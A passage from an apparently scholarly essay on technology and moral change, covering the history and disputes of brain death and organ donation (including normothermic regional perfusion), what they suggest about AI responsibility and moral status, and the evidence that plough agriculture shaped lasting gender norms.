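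But the committee's members had other motives, some of them older. Beecher was mainly concerned with how to treat patients whose comas seemed irreversible. Schwab, a neurologist on the committee, had long been interested in the physical signs of death and had made EEG recordings of a patient in an emergency ward as early as 1941. Fisher's description and the pope's address came at least ten years before the first heart transplant.

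Jonas's proposal helps to separate these motives. If the only problem had been what to do with comatose patients, permission to turn off the ventilator would have solved it without a new definition of death. Surgeons did need a new definition to take organs from a body with a beating heart and still obey the rule that donors must be dead. But withdrawing treatment was itself controversial, so pronouncing the patient dead also made it easier for doctors to do so. The ventilator probably raised the question by itself, while transplantation made it more urgent and favoured one answer.

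In 1981 the presidential commission tried to remove the suspicion by insisting that the only issue was whether these patients were dead. A bad motive would not make the definition wrong, but the definition did need a justification. The standard one came from the neurologist James Bernat and colleagues, also in 1981, thirteen years after the criteria. They argued that the brain coordinates the body's functions, so a ventilated body without a working brain is only a collection of parts and no longer an organism.

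In 1998 another neurologist, Alan Shewmon, collected 175 reports of bodies that had lasted much longer after the diagnosis than this theory suggested. At least fifty were well documented, and the longest lasted more than fourteen years. Critics replied that nobody could tell how common such cases were without knowing how many patients had received the diagnosis. How common they are matters for predicting what will happen to a particular patient, but it matters less for Bernat's argument, since even a few bodies that stay stable for years are evidence that a body can remain an organism without a working brain.

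### Disputes since the statute

Some families refuse to accept a diagnosis of brain death. *The conceptual injustice of the brain death standard* (Choi, 2024) discusses Jahi McMath, a Californian girl whom doctors declared brain dead in 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections to the brain standard. Her body went on growing for four years, until her liver failed. Other families have sued, some on religious grounds, to stop hospitals from disconnecting ventilators. Choi suggests treating these cases as disputes about how people should use the concept of death, which leaves open what death really is.

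Bioethicists have become less certain too. According to Bioethics Today's *'Death' is Like 'Health'*, medical students fifteen years earlier were typically taught that "brain death IS death", with little room for doubt. Even Lizza (2018), who defends the brain standard in *In Defense of Brain Death*, argues that biology alone cannot settle which concept of death to use, and favours a more pluralistic legal definition. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began revising the 1981 statute but paused in 2023 because its drafting committee could not agree.

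A newer technique has since raised doubts about the statute's other standard, the loss of circulation. In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), doctors withdraw life support from a patient with no hope of meaningful recovery, wait for the heart to stop and declare death. Minutes later, they use an external pump to restore the flow of oxygenated blood to part of the body, which keeps the organs in better condition. *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation*, a Blog of the APA post by Daniel Remer, a philosopher who works in transplantation, distinguishes two forms of NRP. One restores blood flow only to the abdomen. The other also restores it to the chest and restarts the heart, while surgeons block the flow to the brain.

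The second form is much more controversial. The statute requires circulation to have stopped irreversibly, but in this procedure doctors deliberately restart it. Supporters reply that the donor has already died and that, without blood reaching the brain, the person cannot come back. This defence relies on the state of the brain, although doctors declared death because the circulation had stopped. Critics believe the procedure violates the dead donor rule. Some hospital staff have told Remer that they feel pressured to take part in procedures they don't fully understand or morally endorse.

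In November 2026 the US transplant system approved its first national policy on NRP, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). Its guidelines are meant to protect donors, but critics say they do little for safety and leave the ethical problems unresolved. Smith's *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death* (2026) goes further, presenting the policy as permission for surgeons to cause the condition that counts as death. Both sides still appeal to the rule that donors must be dead, but they disagree about whether these donors are dead.

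### Could AI be next?

Recent writers draw different lessons from the ventilator. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, warns against expecting too much from conceptual engineering, the deliberate design of new concepts, because a new concept can guide people only if its designers also deal with the moral considerations behind it. Halsband recommends reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. The dispute over NRP supports this warning. Doctors have had an official definition of death for decades, but it does not specify what the dead donor rule is supposed to protect, and whether restarting a donor's heart is acceptable depends partly on that.

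*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) examines networks of AI agents that could order tests or adjust doses with little supervision. It mentions ventilation only briefly, as a precedent, and bases its forecasts on Danaher and Sætra's list of mechanisms and on experience with existing medical AI. If these networks become better than doctors at diagnosis, a doctor who does not use them may seem negligent. When several agents and a doctor contribute to an error, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, and patients may have to accept this in return for better treatment. Doctors could also lose their position as the final authority on treatment.

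Ranisch and Salloch call this informed speculation, and few hospitals have tested such networks. They also distinguish between moral changes that follow from a technology's basic features and those that depend on how people use it. Brain death mostly belongs to the second group. There would have been no such patients without the ventilator, but doctors could have followed Jonas and kept the existing definition of death.

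Could people settle who is responsible for an AI system's actions, or whether it has moral status (whether its interests count for their own sake), the way doctors settled how to decide that a patient had died? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the definition of death from the physiological standard for deciding that it has occurred, and from the clinical tests that show whether a patient meets that standard. In 1968 doctors had a standard and tests before they had an agreed definition. That was enough in practice because other people recognised doctors' authority, the tests gave a clear result, and everyone already accepted that a patient's death affected what doctors could do.

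There is no comparable test for responsibility. Examining an AI system could not show whether the hospital, the doctor or the developer should answer for a mistake, because that depends partly on what each of them owed the patient. Legislators could still assign liability, much as state legislatures adopted the uniform statute. An injured patient would then know whom to sue, but might reasonably still want to know who was to blame. Doctors could not easily settle that question for everyone else either, particularly if Ranisch and Salloch are right that AI will weaken doctors' authority.

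Moral status in AI is even harder to test for, because researchers would have no outcome to check a proposed test against. Doctors could check a flat EEG against what later happened to patients, and many came to see it as a sign that a patient would not survive. Philosophers also disagree about what a test for moral status should measure. The people who know most about AI systems often work for the companies that sell them, so their judgment would attract the same suspicion as the Harvard committee's, and the suspicion would be more justified. Hopster and colleagues also point out that people can use existing concepts to resist change, for instance by insisting that only humans can have moral rights.

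The public would also be involved from the start. Nickel and colleagues observe that the first people to feel moral uncertainty are usually those who must decide how to use a technology. For the ventilator, these were mostly hospital doctors, who could confer in committees and at conferences. Many of those who must decide how to treat a chatbot are ordinary users with no common forum. Nickel and colleagues suspect that social media already cause moral disruption without shared inquiry, by dividing people into groups that argue with each other but reason only with their own members. If opinions about AI divide in the same way, a committee is unlikely to win general acceptance for its criteria, however carefully it chooses them.

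Jonas's caution is easier to apply to AI than the Harvard criteria, because it requires no test. People could treat an AI system as possibly having moral status until they knew more. But Jonas had a clear rule for comatose patients: turn off the ventilator, but do not take the organs while the heart is beating. Nobody has an equally clear rule for AI systems, because it is uncertain whether switching one off, copying it or retraining it would harm it.

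## The plough and beliefs about women's work

Beliefs about whether women should work outside the home vary widely between countries. In World Values Survey interviews in 62 countries between 1999 and 2004, the share of people who agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce ranged from 3.6 per cent in Iceland to 99.6 per cent in Egypt. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that such differences come partly from the tools people's ancestors farmed with. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested her idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* and found that people whose ancestors used the plough hold less equal views of men's and women's roles today, even if they were born in Europe to immigrant parents.

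### Boserup's hypothesis

Boserup compared shifting cultivation, in which people work the soil by hand with hoes and digging sticks, with plough cultivation, in which they or their animals pull a plough through it. Pulling a plough or controlling the animal takes upper-body strength, a strong grip and bursts of power, which gave men an advantage. Ploughing is also hard to combine with looking after small children, which women do in almost every society. A team of oxen is harder to leave than a hoe when a child needs attention, and more dangerous to have a child near. Ploughed fields also need less weeding, which was usually a job for women and children. Since preparing the soil takes about a third of the time spent on farming, men came to do most of the work in the fields and women most of the work at home.

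Alesina and colleagues explain how a habit becomes a norm by treating cultural beliefs as rules of thumb, which save people from working out the best action every time. In a plough society, the rule that women belong at home usually suited the way the household got its food, so it spread. It could then survive after most people had left farming. Laws on property or voting might reinforce it, and so might industries that mainly employ men. Even without such support, people tend to keep a rule of thumb because it saves them from thinking the matter through again. Marriage customs may also help. Hopster and colleagues point out that plough societies tend to have dowries, which the bride's parents pay, and that these strengthen a family's preference for sons.

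Boserup's hypothesis is about where women worked. It does not imply that women in plough societies worked fewer hours or were worse off than women who farmed with hoes.

### From ethnic groups to modern countries

Alesina and colleagues took their historical evidence from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, George Peter Murdock's database of 1,265 ethnic groups as they lived before industrialisation. Of the 1,156 groups with information on the plough, 159 used it. The atlas also rates who did the farm work, from 1 (only men) to 5 (only women), with an average of 3.0. Among otherwise similar groups, the rating was 0.88 lower where people ploughed, a big difference given the standard deviation of 1.0. The division of labour had apparently spread well beyond ploughing. In a smaller but more detailed sample, women in plough societies did a lower share of every farming task, including planting and tending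 crops, where strength matters less.

The researchers matched each of 7,612 modern languages to one of these groups. They then combined a map of languages with a map of population to estimate the share of people in each country or district whose ancestors used the plough.

They then compared countries, allowing for present income and for historical conditions such as climate and political organisation. Where everyone had plough-using ancestors, women's labour force participation was 12.4 percentage points lower than where nobody did (average 51 per cent). The share of firms with a woman among the main owners was 15.2 points lower (average 35 per cent), and women's share of seats in parliament was 4.8 points lower (average 12 per cent). The last result appears only after allowing for income, because countries with a history of ploughing tend to be richer and richer countries elect more women.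 Plough ancestry explained 6 per cent of the variation in labour force participation, so most of the differences between countries must have other causes.

Europe has a reputation for equality between the sexes even though Europeans ploughed for many centuries, which seems to contradict the hypothesis. Alesina and colleagues reply that Western countries are less exceptional than people there think. In 2000 the United States ranked 50th of 156 countries for women's share of national political positions. The pattern remains when they leave out either Europe and countries such as the United States and Australia, or sub-Saharan Africa, where few groups ploughed. But because nearly everyone in Western Europe has plough-using ancestors, the hypothesis cannot explain why Western European countries differ from one another.

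### Neighbours and immigrants' children

Because controls cannot capture every difference between countries, Alesina and colleagues also compared people within countries. The World Values Survey records where people live but not their ethnicity, so the researchers inferred ancestry from the district. Within the same country, people in districts with more plough ancestry held less equal views about jobs and political leadership, but women there were no less likely to work. Censuses from eight countries allowed a better test because they record ethnicity. Among 4.5 million women, those from plough-using groups were on average 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district. The difference was clear in six of the eight countries. The exceptions were Mongolia, where people had lived mainly by herding and so even groups with ploughs did little farming,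 and the Philippines, which the researchers could not explain.

The plough could have had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, or on the laws and labour markets around them. Data on immigrants' children help separate these possibilities, because the children grow up under the institutions of their new country but learn many of their beliefs from their parents. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people with only plough-using ancestors and people with none.

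| Comparison | Women in the labour force | Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 12.4 lower | 19.3 higher |
| Between districts of the same country | No clear difference | 10.0 higher (weak evidence) |
| Between ethnic groups in the same district | 4.0 lower | No data |
| Between daughters of immigrants to the United States | 4.3 to 6.2 lower | No data |
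| Between children of immigrants in Europe | No data | 7.0 to 9.4 higher |

The differences among immigrants' children are about a third to a half as large as the differences between countries. Alesina and colleagues infer that families pass on roughly that share of the plough's effect as beliefs. The estimate is only approximate, because emigrants are not a random sample of their home country's population and may settle among compatriots who keep the old customs.

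### Did the plough cause the difference?

Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that influenced who got the plough but had no other connection with beliefs about women. They used the kind of crops the land suited. Wheat, barley and rye have short growing seasons and need large fields prepared quickly, so a plough is very useful. Sorghum and millet need less land and grow on thin, sloping or rocky soil, where a plough is less useful or does not work at all. Beliefs about women could not change the climate or the slope of the hills. So if descendants of people on wheat land have less equal norms than descendants of people on millet land, earlier beliefs are an unlikely explanation and the plough is a plausible one.

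Land suited to wheat, barley and rye made the plough much more common. When the researchers used only the differences in ploughing that the land predicted, the estimated reduction in women's labour force participation grew from 12.4 to 21.6 percentage points. They suggest the first estimate was too low because more advanced societies were more likely to adopt the plough, and their descendants tend to be richer, with more women in paid work.

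This method requires the land to have affected norms only through the plough. Alesina and colleagues checked that differences in slope, soil depth, temperature and rainfall did not explain their results. But they also found that women's labour force participation is about 19 percentage points higher where people's ancestors lived on land suited to sorghum and millet, although such land had no clear effect on whether those ancestors ploughed. Something about the land or its crops besides the plough therefore seems to matter. A statistical test also clearly rejects the hypothesis that the two kinds of land imply the same effect of the plough on labour force participation, though it does not reject it for firm ownership or seats in parliament. The larger estimate is therefore less reliable than it appears.

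### Later re-examinations

Other researchers have mostly confirmed the pattern between countries, but they disagree about immigrants' children. Baiardi and Naghi re-analysed the data with machine learning in 2024 and found an even larger negative effect on women's labour force participation, according to FORRT's *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Machine learning can allow for background differences without assuming that each has a straight-line effect, but only if those differences have been measured.

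Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, found that the plough had no clear effect on men's labour force participation, which supports the idea that it specifically affected women. The link with women's participation held in every year from 1991 to 2022, and it held after correcting for the tendency of neighbouring countries to resemble each other. Using a folklore database, Vu also found that countries with more plough ancestry have more stories in which men are dominant and women are occupied at home. Folklore is closer to a measure of norms than employment is, although it cannot show when the stories took this form.

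Vu then looked at immigrants' children in a newer survey covering 75 countries of residence, and found that plough ancestry had no significant effect on whether they thought men had more right to scarce jobs. An effect appeared only when Vu allowed it to vary with how much the ancestral climate had changed from generation to generation between the years 500 and 1900. Giuliano and Nunn had earlier proposed that customs are more worth keeping when one's children will live in similar conditions. Vu estimates that the plough's effect is strong where the ancestral climate was very stable and about zero where its instability was average for the sample. This result is tentative, because the new survey had at most 5,846 immigrants' children, far fewer than the original study, and when Vu tried the same approach on the original data, the role of climate was too uncertain to confirm.

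The harshest assessment is *Persistence*, a critical review of seven studies of long-lasting historical effects, prepared for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. *Persistence* points out that Alesina and colleagues examined five outcomes, and that testing several outcomes makes an impressive result more likely to turn up by luck. After a correction for this, the instrumental-variable estimate for labour force participation was no longer statistically significant. The correction may be too strict because it treats the five outcomes as unrelated, when beliefs about women's jobs are obviously related to whether women have jobs.

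The reviewer's objection to controlling for income is more serious. A country's income may depend on both its history of ploughing and how many women work. If so, comparing only countries with similar incomes can create a link between ploughing and women's work that does not otherwise exist. For the American daughters of immigrants, the reviewer found no significant effect without the income control, whereas Alesina and colleagues had reported similar results with and without it. For immigrants' children in Europe, the relationship reversed depending on whether the reviewer controlled for income. The reviewer concludes that there is weak evidence of a lasting effect, and that it probably works mainly through institutions and other factors outside the family.

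The pattern across countries therefore seems solid, and the plough plausibly caused part of it. It is much less certain that families have handed down the belief for centuries.

### Divergence

Even if the plough caused the whole pattern, this would not show that any society changed its morals. Hopster and colleagues observe that nobody knows what people believed about women before they began to plough. These people might have been foragers with fairly equal norms or herders whose norms were already unequal. Ploughing may therefore have made some societies less equal, or it may have kept them unequal while others changed. Because the evidence comes from comparing societies with and without the plough, Hopster and colleagues call the case "paradigm divergence", meaning that the two groups came to have different norms, whatever norms they started with.

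Norms can also change a great deal within a generation while the differences between societies persist. Among American women aged 35 to 44, labour force participation rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970, despite the country's long history of ploughing. Alesina and colleagues found a similar gap between plough and non-plough countries in data from the 1950s and 1960s.

### Intelligence in place of energy

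Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* (2021) adapts Morris's theory to AI by replacing energy capture with intelligence. Danaher defines an axiology as a set of views about what is good or bad, whose interests count and which values matter most. His model distinguishes societies by whether they favour individual, collective or artificial intelligence for solving their problems, and assigns different values to each.

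A society that depends on individuals' ideas may have reason to protect individual freedom and reward achievement, while one that depends on people thinking and working in groups may have more reason to prize loyalty and cooperation. If machines did most of the problem-solving, a society might have less practical need for either set of values, and people might care more about what they receive than about what they accomplish.

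Danaher presents the model as a tentative planning tool for mapping the values that future societies might hold, without predicting which they will choose. Danaher also expects technology and values to influence each other, since people's values affect which technologies they build.

The plough case supports this model better than it supports Morris's in one respect. Morris puts hoe farmers and plough farmers in the same stage, but their descendants have different norms, most likely because the two groups of farmers divided work between men and women differently. If that division of labour can shape beliefs about women long after most people have stopped farming, then a division of labour between people and AI systems might also shape lasting beliefs about which work and which decisions are properly human. For example, a norm that doctors should defer to software could outlast the software's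 advantage over doctors.

But we cannot use the plough to predict which beliefs AI will encourage. Boserup explained men's advantage in ploughing by strength and childcare, which stayed much the same for centuries, whereas the tasks at which AI systems outperform people change from year to year. A division of labour can also have surprising consequences later. Alesina and colleagues cite research by Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff on the north-eastern United States, where women were relatively unproductive on farms and did little of the farm work. This left them free to take jobs in the early factories, and they were among the first to enter industry.

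The plough also doesn't show how fast values might change. For most groups, the *Ethnographic Atlas* does not record when people adopted the plough, so Alesina and colleagues could not estimate how long the norms took to form, or whether early adopters have less equal norms than late ones. They also found no sign that any group gave up the plough after adopting it. AI is unlikely to provide such steady conditions. If Vu is right that customs last longest where each generation lives much as the previous one did, norms that form around today's AI systems may not last long enough for parents to pass them on. Laws and institutions could still preserve those norms, which is mainly how the plough's influence survived if the reviewer in *Persistence* is right.

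Alesina and colleagues could also compare plough users with 997 groups that had no plough. If AI spreads to every country within a few years, no countries without it will be left to compare, although researchers could still compare countries that use AI for different kinds of work. To find out whether any society's morals had changed, they would need a record of what people believed beforehand. Nobody can obtain that record for the plough, but researchers studying AI can still collect some of it now.
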